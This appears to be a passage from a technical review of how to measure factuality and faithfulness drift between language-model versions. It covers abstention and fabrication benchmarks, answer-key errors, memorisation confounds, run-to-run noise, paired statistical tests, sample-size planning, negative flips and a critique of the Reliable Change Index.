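Phi-3 medium got 75.8% of the questions right when the text contained the answer, close to the best model's 80.1%, so an ordinary reading test would not have revealed its weakness. Gemma 2 27B beat GPT-4 Turbo when the answer was missing but did far worse when the text contradicted itself. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best score for missing answers was still only 71.8%.

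GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any text. When given an article supporting a false answer, it gave the article's answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. GPT-4o was not clearly wrong to do this. The prompt told it to use only the supplied text, but a model that answers "wood is buoyant" has told the user the truth, and the multiple-choice format left no way to reply that the article is mistaken. Fan and colleagues' objection that tests of this sort measure instruction following is strongest here. A new version of a model could also score lower because it more readily rejects false documents, which many users would welcome. In *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters trained for legal and tax work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) still use *FaithEval* but leave out the science questions.

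Warning a model about possible conflicts can also make it less accurate on ordinary, consistent texts. With such a warning in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on these texts fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%. A test that always includes the warning measures more cautious behavior than most people get when they use the model.

### When the answer key is wrong

A program gives the same reply the same score every time, which no judge can guarantee, but the score can still be wrong. Besides "unknown", the lenient version of the *FaithEval* scoring rule accepts any reply containing "no answer", "no information", "unclear" or "not". A model that answered the Dallas question with "carpooling, not transit" would get credit for abstaining. The lenient rule changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than a point, but it raised Phi-3 medium's from 7.4% to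 25.3%. A new version of a model could seem more faithful merely because it used the word "not" more often.

Strict matching has the opposite problem, in that it can reject correct answers. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. The passage mentions a round trip of at most 10 km through all sites in Milan. A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" scores zero because the wording doesn't match any of the three reference answers.

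SQuAD 2.0 has more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, which people wrote to look like answerable ones. On a sample of 10,000 questions, about half of them unanswerable, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the questions they should have declined. Open-weight models without extra training answered between 29% and 51%.

Even the low figures may overstate how often models invent answers. Sekharan and colleagues showed another model, GPT-6 Luna, the passage, the question and the answer, without revealing that the question was supposed to be unanswerable. It judged that the passage supported more than 90% of the two leading models' answers that the key marked false. If it was right, these models invent an answer to about 1% of the unanswerable questions, and most of their apparent errors are errors in the answer key. But the question writers meant to mislead careless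 readers, and GPT-6 Luna may have made the same mistakes as the two models. Sekharan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a disagreement with the key, not as proof that the key is wrong. Until a person checks a sample of the disputed answers, a difference of a point or two between recent models on this test means very little.

Deleting evidence from a solvable problem gives a more reliable answer key than writing an unanswerable question from scratch. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with language puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Removing one example makes the puzzle unsolvable and leaves the rest unchanged. Deletion is harder to get right in ordinary prose. None of the 18 models in *FaithEval* reached 25% on the missing-answer items adapted from SearchQA, a set of trivia questions with search results. These low scores may mean that the editing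 left some of the evidence in place, or that the models had learned the answers in training and gave them anyway.

### Documents generated from a database

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, reversed the usual order of work to get a reliable answer key, creating the facts before the documents. In this method, called RIKER, a program fills a database with invented people, companies, rents and dates. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales agents' reports and employee evaluations, varying the tone, section order and standard phrases. The same people recur across documents, so an agent who arranged a lease may also have an evaluation. No language model writes any of the text, and the database holds the answer to every question.

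About half the questions ask for something in a single document, such as the monthly rent. Another 40% require several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. The remaining 10% test whether the model invents answers. Some of these questions ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. The program takes these names from an unused part of the list that supplied the real ones, so they look just as plausible. Others ask about a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only right replies are "unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and RIKER counts any specific answer as a fabrication.

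Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models, using 172 billion tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of words is). For each model, the table shows the share of probes that the model answered with a fabrication, at the temperature where that share was lowest.

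| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the probes even at 32,000 tokens. Only 11 of the 35 models ran at 200,000 tokens, and all 11 fabricated answers to more than 10% of the probes at that length. GLM 4.5, the best model at shorter lengths, was not among them, and the study left out proprietary models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The results therefore don't establish a 10% minimum fabrication rate for long documents in general.

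The 1.19% figure is less precise than it looks. Most of the published percentages at that length are consistent with a set of 126 probe questions. Over eight runs, that would make 1,008 replies, of which GLM 4.5 fabricated 12. Because the runs repeat the same questions, all 12 could come from two questions. The figure is also the lowest of several, and choosing the lowest tends to make a model look better than it is. At the temperature that gave GLM 4.5 its best overall accuracy, it fabricated 1.88%.

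Using too few questions can give a misleading fabrication rate. The 2025 study had only about 11 questions at 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 40.9% of them, compared with roughly 7% on the larger set. Running each question eight times did not make the 11 questions more representative.

Roig's results favour a temperature of zero, if anything. Zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of the combinations of model, text length and hardware, far more than the 25% expected by chance with four settings. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, because one of the three settings above zero had the lowest rate in the other 53%. That seems mistaken, since one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. At long lengths, however, zero made some models much more likely to repeat themselves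 endlessly. Hardware made little difference, except for an anomaly in one model that probably came from the software serving it.

The most useful finding for anyone comparing versions concerns the relation between finding facts and refraining from inventing them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5% of questions about a single document and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. On the probes, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5%. The two abilities are not unrelated, since the best models were good at both, but a high score for one doesn't guarantee the other. Nor does size explain the difference. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. A new version could get better at finding facts and worse at admitting that one is missing, so a test for factuality drift needs both kinds of question.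 (The 35 models include several successive releases from the same families, some of which changed in just this way.)

### How far generated documents resemble real ones

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and the company Signal65 donated the computing time. Kamiwaza made none of the tested models, so it had no obvious reason to favour one, though it may gain if customers adopt its method. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the results with a different test.

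The generated documents have none of the scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and contradictions found in real archives. Roig argues only that passing the test is necessary, because a system that fails on tidy generated documents will also fail on real ones. Even that is doubtful, because the test uses many short, similar documents. In the 2025 study, the 32,000-token collection contained 110 documents of about 300 tokens each, and the 200,000-token collection contained 637. A model might mix up two tenants among so many near-identical documents and still cope with a single contract as long as the whole collection.

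Real users also seldom ask about people who don't exist. They are more likely to ask something that the document almost answers. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, used questions of this kind, which physicians had written from the referral before seeing the radiologist's report. About a quarter had no answer in the report. Thirteen recent models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of those unanswerable questions. Two of the models were also in Roig's 2026 study. Llama 4 Maverick gave false answers to 22.7% of the unanswerable radiology questions and 28.1% of Roig's probes at 32,000 tokens. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 26.0% and 44.4%. The test on generated documents ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them, though a comparison of only two models is weak evidence.

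One advantage of generated documents is that an evaluator can generate a new test of the same difficulty if a model may have trained on the old one. When Roig tried this with four sets of documents, overall accuracy varied by 1.5 points for the two best models and by 6.1 points for the weakest. Fabrication rates were less stable. Qwen3 235B's rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets of questions about the same documents. An evaluator who tested a model's old version on one set and its new version on another could mistake that difference for drift.

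### How to score a refusal

A model that replies "unknown" to every question never fabricates an answer. On the SQuAD sample, it would also be right about half the time, since 5,010 of the 10,000 questions are unanswerable. Llama 3 8B, without extra training, scored only 56.9% on the same questions.

An error rate therefore needs an answer rate beside it. Sinha and McDonald use two measures:

false-answer rate = unanswerable questions that the model answers / all unanswerable questions

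over-abstention rate = answerable questions that the model declines / all answerable questions

Most evaluations of this kind report a single score instead. A correct refusal scores 1, a wrong decision about whether to answer scores 0, and any other answer gets partial credit for the words it shares with the reference answer. The table gives all three figures for six of the models.

| Model | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate | Single score |
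|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3% | 10.0% | 0.748 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 8.3% | 0.738 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 0.717 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% | 0.714 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.7% | 6.1% | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 0.676 |

With only 154 unanswerable questions, many of these differences could be chance. The gap in false answers between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick is too large for that, yet their single scores differ by only 0.007. Sonnet gave 18 false answers and declined 59 answerable questions, while Maverick gave 35 false answers and declined 28. Maverick gave 17 more false answers but made 31 fewer needless refusals, so Sonnet is preferable for uses where one false answer does more harm than about two needless refusals.

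A small change in the prompt can also move a model along this trade-off. Sinha and McDonald added a worked example with an unanswerable question, about gallstones in a patient whose gallbladder had already been removed. Twelve of the thirteen models then declined more answerable questions. In total, the models withdrew 272 answers, about three-quarters of them reasonably good, and gave a net 55 fewer false ones. Part of that difference arises because answerable questions outnumbered unanswerable ones three to one. The models' skill at finding the right words in the report did not change, so the lower rate of false answers reflects greater caution rather than better reading.

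Changing a setting within the same model can also change how often it declines to answer. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of systems that retrieve their own documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable ones. With its reasoning mode switched on, it declined 73.7% and attempted 96.0%. A developer who looked only at refusals would conclude that reasoning had made the model worse. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench, which pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones in each of its 20 datasets to help prevent this mistake.

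*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals under more realistic conditions, using 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages that a search retrieved from the web and from private documents. People marked which passages were relevant and wrote full-length reference answers. For some questions, the search found nothing useful, so the right response was to decline. The best model did so in only 31% of those cases. More often, the models summarized whatever they received. As with any refusal rate, a model could easily raise this figure by declining more often across the board. But the test captures a common failure that tests with invented names miss, in which the passages are on topic but don't contain the answer.

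Some questions can be only partly answered from the supplied text. Suppose a user asks how many passengers the Aurora carried in 2024 and how many people work on it. The best reply gives the passenger figure, 46,300, and adds that the passage doesn't mention the crew. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests such questions and finds that an ordinary faithfulness checker handles the replies badly. On 20 hand-labelled replies, the claim-based score from *Ragas* flagged every one as containing something unsupported, including the five that a person had judged clean. One reason is that it treats "I don't have that information" as a claim that the text fails to support. A model version that learned to admit gaps in its sources could therefore get a lower faithfulness score.

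The result also depended on the judge. With one Claude model as judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than the model it was compared with, on a scale from 0 to 1, but with another Claude model as judge, the two were indistinguishable.

Models also sometimes deny the premise, for example by replying that the Aurora has no captain. In *DeclineCraft*, such denials made up 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions when the system searched once. The passage supports the denial no more than it would support an invented name, so a scoring rule that counts the denial as a refusal gives credit for an unsupported claim.

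### When memory passes for reading

Most reading tests use public texts, especially Wikipedia, which nearly all language models were trained on. A correct answer may therefore come from the training data instead of the supplied passage, and the score is the same either way.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, took passages from six reading tests and used Wikipedia's revision history to find later versions, keeping only edits that preserved the answer. All eight models in the study have public training data, so the researchers could measure how close each edited passage was in meaning to the same article in a model's training data, on a scale where 1 is the closest. Finally, they removed every question that a model could answer without the passage.

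Accuracy fell as the passages became less similar to what the models had seen. For example, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo 2 7B got 71.1% right when similarity was above 0.9 and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. On average across models and tests, accuracy dropped by about 6.6 points for each 0.1 decrease in similarity, though the drop varied a lot. People who answered samples of the same questions did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the edits had not made the passages harder to understand.

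A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, possibly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They removed those the model answered correctly without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer would score close to zero. OLMo 2 may have done nearly that with unfamiliar text. However, heavily rewritten passages are presumably rare, so the lowest figures are the least certain. The effect was weaker on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts from several articles.

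All eight models are small (at most 13 billion parameters) and were much weaker than the best models of their time. Larger models understand a supplied text better but also recall more from training, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

What a model remembers from training affects its score differently across the designs in this section. Remembering the answer raises the score when the text contains it, but lowers the score when the text omits it or contradicts common knowledge, because the model replies with a fact it should have ignored. Memory doesn't help with Roig's generated documents, since the people and companies in them are invented. A new model version trained on a later copy of the web might therefore improve on the answerable half of SQuAD and get worse on the missing-answer half of *FaithEval*, with no change in how accurately it uses the supplied text.

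An easy way to check whether a model already knows the answers is to run each question without its text. If the model answers correctly, its answer with the text is poor evidence that it used the text. The check isn't perfect, because some answers are easy to guess. In *DeclineCraft*, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% without any documents on questions about web pages newer than its training data. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model should run the check on both and compare them on the questions that neither answers correctly without the text. Otherwise, the newer version may score higher only because the text was in its training data.

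## Telling a one-off error from a lasting change

If a version of a model answers the same question about the same text ten times, it may make an unsupported claim in none of the runs, some of them or all of them. Each test item therefore has a probability of an unsupported answer under each version, and an evaluator can estimate that probability only by running the item repeatedly. An item with a low probability will occasionally produce a one-off error, whereas factuality drift is a change in the probabilities between versions.

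*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes between "transient" hallucinations, where repeated answers vary, and "stubborn" ones, where the model keeps giving the same wrong fact. Made-up references can be transient. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal references from Italian tax judgments, and two runs over the same 50 judgments fabricated different references. Someone who thought the runs came from an old and a new version of the model would conclude that the update had fixed some errors and introduced others, although nothing had changed.

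### How much answers vary on their own

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured this variation in a working system that answers questions about product documentation and chooses its own searches. They ran each of 739 questions ten times. The system found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. A judge then compared every pair of answers to the same question and found that about 24% of the pairs (8,092 of some 33,000) differed in meaning.

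Most of those pairs had already diverged before the final answer, for instance because one run searched for four things at once and the other for three. But in 185 pairs, the two runs followed the same steps and still made contradictory factual claims. To measure drift in the model, an evaluator should store the retrieved passages and give the same ones to both versions of the model, because a difference in search can otherwise be mistaken for a drop in the model's faithfulness.

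Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest next word, doesn't remove the variation. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), three attempts at temperature zero got different labels in 9 of 60 combinations of question and system. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes a case where nine out of ten runs gave the same verdict, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite one. The paper treats this as instability, though an unannounced change by the provider would look the same. Ten runs in one afternoon can understate how much a model varies over a week, so it is safer to spread the runs over several days and alternate between the two versions.

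Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. It can also exaggerate small changes between versions. For example, if the probability of error on a question with a one-word answer rises from 45% to 55%, the model at temperature zero goes from almost never being wrong to almost always being wrong.

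The checker can also be a source of noise. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports three runs of each of four checking methods. Of the confirmed hallucinations that a method caught at least once, it caught only about 12% in all three runs and more than half in just one. The classifier in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests traits such as self-interest, was far more consistent. It gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them again, and most of the noise came from the models being tested. An evaluator can find out how noisy a checker is with little effort by having it score a few hundred stored answers twice.

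### Two items, ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator asks the old and new versions of a model two questions about the ferry Aurora, putting each question to each version ten times. On the question about the ferry's grant, the old version gives an unsupported answer once and the new version twice. On the question about the timetable, the old version gives an unsupported answer once and the new version seven times.

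Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such counts would be if the version made no difference. The timetable question had 8 failures in 20 runs. If chance alone decided which runs failed, the failures could fall in 125,970 equally likely ways, and 2,490 of these give a split at least as uneven as 1 and 7. The p-value is therefore 2,490 / 125,970, or about 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce such a split. For the grant question, three failures can't split more evenly than 1 and 2, so p is 1 and the result gives no evidence that the version made a difference.

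Ten runs are enough to detect only large changes. Even a rise from 1 failure to 6 gives p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Testing many items can also make an unchanged model appear to have changed, because some items will raise false alarms by chance. A threshold of 0.05 allows false alarms on up to 50 of every 1,000 unchanged items. Fisher's test is stricter than that with so few runs. If both versions fail an item half the time, the test raises a false alarm about 1.3% of the time, so 1,000 such items would produce around 13.

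The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 items, the threshold becomes 0.00005. With ten runs per version, only a complete reversal, from no failures to ten, gives a p-value below that. The p-value for the timetable question is far above the threshold. More runs help. In the earlier example, the error appeared in 1 of 20 runs under the old version and 15 of 20 under the new one, which gives p = 0.00001 and passes.

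A less severe correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items instead of trying to avoid every one. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k whose p-value is at most k × q / m, and flags every item up to that rank. Here m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share of false alarms. With q at 10% and 1,000 items, the timetable question would be flagged if at least 199 other items had p-values as small or smaller. The procedure suits an evaluator who plans to read the flagged answers anyway.

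Choosing test questions because the model got them wrong can produce a false improvement. Suppose a company adds a question to its test set whenever a customer complains about the answer. If the model gets one of these questions wrong in one run out of twenty, it has a 95% chance of answering correctly on a retest. It will usually seem to have improved even if the company retests the same version. Old failures help show what can go wrong, but comparing two versions requires fresh runs of both on all of the questions.

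### Comparing whole test sets

A thousand items can reveal a change in the overall failure rate even when no single item has enough runs to show one. Suppose each version answers the same 1,000 questions once. The old version fails 50 and the new version fails 70, including 25 that both fail.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 905 | 45 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 25 |

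McNemar's test looks only at the 70 questions on which the versions differ. If they were equally faithful, each of these questions would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other. The split here is 45 to 25, and the test statistic is

(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7

which gives p of about 0.02. A test that ignored the pairing, as if each version had answered a different 1,000 questions, would give about 0.06. The counts of 50 and 70 are the same in both calculations. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for any version, and that difficulty cancels when an evaluator subtracts one version's result from the other's.

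A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the change might be. With b questions newly failed, c newly passed and n in total, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 0.83 points here. The new version's unsupported rate is therefore 2.0 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6. The unpaired interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1. If each version answers every question several times, the evaluator averages the runs for each question first and works with the differences between those averages. Treating ten runs of 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow, a point that also applies to Roig's eight runs of each model.

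A non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equally faithful. If the new version had failed 55 questions, with 35 newly failed and 30 newly passed, the rise of half a point would be well within chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* proposes then reporting an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Here that interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8, so the bound is plus or minus 1.8 points. The unsupported rate could have risen from 5% to nearly 7% even though the test found no significant change.

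The same paper recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing it with anything else. The true difference is then zero, so any difference the test measures is noise. Across 40 model configurations, the 95% intervals for one battery of questions excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. But in another of its checks, readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a difference of that size between versions on different machines may not come from the versions.

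Comparing a model with itself also shows that totals are much steadier than individual decisions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice, under nominally identical conditions, which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. The first run kept 493 and the second 509, but they disagreed on 94 records, with 39 kept only by the first and 55 only by the second. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a more extreme contrast when they varied the prompt on a multiple-choice medical test without supplied texts. Accuracy varied by less than about half a point, while the chosen answer changed on more than half of the questions.

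### Several questions about one document

The calculations so far assume that the items are independent. Faithfulness tests often break this assumption because they include several questions about each document. If a model misreads a contract, it may get every question about it wrong, and ten such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Clustered standard errors account for the correlation between questions about the same document by adding up the deviations within each document before squaring them. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the calculation treated the questions as independent, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, clustering increased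 the standard error by only 10%.

These figures are for a single model's score. The effect on a difference between two versions can be smaller, because a document that is hard for both versions lowers both scores and largely cancels out. This doesn't happen with documents that the old version understood and the new one misreads. In the example above, if 30 of the 45 newly failed questions concerned three contracts, the p-value of 0.02 would greatly overstate the evidence.

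Claims within an answer need the same treatment because a single mistake can spoil several of them, as in the measles summary. If several answers concern the same document, an evaluator who reports the rate of unsupported claims should group the claims by document, not just by answer. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that handles paired and clustered comparisons and corrects for multiple tests. Its routines are decades old, according to the paper, but evaluators have often reported scores without error bars.

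### How many items a one-point change needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how small a change a test could detect. With the usual settings, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. Turned around, this gives the number of items:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect, V is the variance of the difference between the versions on one item, and 7.85 is roughly 2.8 squared. Miller splits the variance into

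V = ω² + σ²_old / K + σ²_new / K

where K is the number of runs per item. The σ² terms are run-to-run noise, which shrinks as K grows. The term ω² reflects real differences between versions that vary from item to item, and no number of runs removes it.

Suppose the unsupported rate rises from 5% to 6% and single runs of the two versions disagree on 7% of items, as in the example above. If run-to-run noise accounts for 5 of those 7 percentage points, the requirements are as follows.

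| Design | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Different items for each version, one run | 8,200 per version |
| Same items, one run per version | 5,500 |
| Same items, ten runs per version | 2,000 |

The last design needs the fewest documents but the most answers, 40,000 compared with 11,000 for single runs. It makes sense when documents are scarce or need expert preparation. If an evaluator can generate documents easily, more items are a better use of the same number of answers and cover more kinds of text. With 1,000 items and single runs, the smallest detectable change is about 2.3 points, so a test of that size would usually miss a one-point change.

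Repetition helps more when run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of V. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of V for many model pairs and found that run-to-run noise is typically the larger. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8, and also averaging runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's examples come from mathematics and programming, where long chains of reasoning give a model many chances to make errors, so repetition may help less with short answers from a supplied text.

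Checker errors further increase the number of items needed to detect a change. A checker with GPT-4o's error rates on the first FACTS set would make a true change of one point appear as a change of half a point. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the observed change, so this effect alone roughly quadruples it.

### Negative flips

In the example above, the new version fails 45 questions that the old version passed. These failures, called negative flips, matter to users in a way that the overall rate doesn't, because a customer who has relied on a correct answer for months gains nothing when the new version starts answering someone else's question correctly.

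There are two common ways to calculate the negative flip rate. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 45 / 950, or 4.7%, here. Dividing by all 1,000 items gives 4.5%. The gap is larger when the old version got few items right. If it got 100 of 1,000 items right and the new version got 50 of those wrong, the rate would be 50% by the first method and 5% by the second.

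Some flips happen without a model update. In the screening experiment with GPT-5.4, the first run correctly kept 261 eligible records, and a second run of the same model dropped 14 of them, a negative flip rate of 5.4%. The flip rate between an old and a new version is hard to interpret until the evaluator subtracts the rate between two runs of the old version.

Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of small open-weight models, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, and asked whether any sign available when a model answers could warn of a flip. They also studied the change from Llama 2 to 3 as a special case. Each version answered each question once at temperature zero. The simplest warning sign is the new version's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to its own answer. The researchers scored each sign by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen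 flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Negative flip rate, five updates | AUROC of confidence, items the old version got right | AUROC of confidence, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29–47% | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
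| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

The highest rate comes from the update from Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3. On MATH, the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, although its accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Some of the other high rates are less alarming because accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a new version that also guesses will miss three out of four of the questions the old version guessed correctly.

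The last column is the one that matters in practice, because an operator seldom knows which of the old version's answers were right. Low confidence is a good warning sign on exam questions only after someone removes the questions the old version got wrong. Otherwise, it mostly picks out questions that are hard for both versions.

Sheng and Lu also tried signs that compare the two versions directly. One is likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new answer is under the new version than under the old. These comparisons added the most on programming and harder mathematics, but no sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Low confidence in the old version's answer predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro but hardly at all on some programming tests.

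The practical use would be to send risky questions back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this for 10% of the questions in three cases, and only one showed a clear gain. On HumanEval, after the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, the fallback repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three of 164 problems. However, Sheng and Lu chose the warning sign after seeing the results. In the other two cases, the fallback lost about as many correct answers as it recovered. The method also needs the models' internal probabilities, which providers of closed models don't fully expose.

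### The Reliable Change Index

A flip between two single runs can be noise, and a real change can fail to produce one. If an item's error probability rises from 10% to 40%, the most likely outcome is still that both versions pass it. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, deals with this by borrowing the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. In Cacioli's version, the test item takes the place of the patient:

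RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

Here p_old and p_new are the shares of runs that each version got right, and S_diff is the estimated noise in their difference. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Cacioli ran 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro ten times on each of four small models. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. The index classed 21% of the items as changed in the first pair and 28% in the second, and almost as many items got worse as improved. The losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, while both improved in economics and psychology.

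For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with single runs at temperature zero. Single runs showed no change on 179 of the 425 items that the index classed as changed, or 42%. They also flagged 329 flips, of which the index classed 83, or 25%, as no reliable change. (The abstract calls these 25% of "unchanged items", but the 25% is a share of the flagged flips. As a share of the items that the index classed as unchanged, it is about 5%.)

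The index behind these percentages has a serious flaw. It uses one noise estimate for every item in a pair, 0.085 for Llama, and treats a difference of 1.96 times that estimate, or 0.167, as significant. With ten runs, any change of two or more correct answers therefore counts as reliable. But if a version gets an item right half the time, the standard error of its share of correct answers over ten runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.16. The noise in the difference between two such versions is √2 times that, about 0.22, so a change on such an item would have to reach five answers out of ten to be significant by the same rule.

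If both versions get an item right half the time, their numbers of correct answers over ten runs each will differ by two or more on about half of such items, and the index will count each of those differences as a reliable change. For items that both versions get right 90% of the time, the false alarm rate is about 24%. A fall from 9 correct answers to 7 would count as a reliable deterioration, although Fisher's test gives it a p-value of 0.58.

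The estimate is so low because it is an average, and both versions always got more than half of the items right or always got them wrong, which leaves almost no noise in those items. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single estimate is a simplification but calls it conservative, because separate estimates by difficulty led to even more reliable changes. That is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss arithmetic, which follows directly from the design.

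The paper's counts of reliably changed items for the Llama pair also disagree. One passage gives 426, which matches the figure of 21% of the benchmark. Another gives 591, made up of 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations. Neither count matches the number of items that met the published threshold, a change of at least 0.2, which the paper reports as 56.4% of the 952 analyzed items, or about 537.

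This affects Cacioli's test against chance. Shuffling the version labels 1,000 times showed that chance would seldom produce more than 229 improvements. The count of 321 is well above that limit, but the other set of figures implies only about 220, which is below it. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of 426 changes would also give a limit of almost exactly 229. If that is what the shuffling did, it tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, not how many of the changes were real.

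Single runs surely miss many real changes, because this follows from the probabilities. The 42% figure is probably too high, since some of the changes that single runs "missed" were noise. An evaluator can keep the idea but replace the noise estimate, using either Fisher's test for each item with a correction for multiple tests or a model in which the noise can depend on the item's own error rate.

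The questions in Cacioli and in Sheng and Lu came from exams, mathematics and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong. Neither tested answers from a supplied text, so applying their results to faithfulness is an inference. The statistics apply to any pass-or-fail verdict, but the flip rates may not carry over. Flips could be more common because a summary with 20 claims has more ways to go wrong than a multiple-choice answer, or less common because the supplied text gives both versions the same evidence.

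### The same rate with different errors

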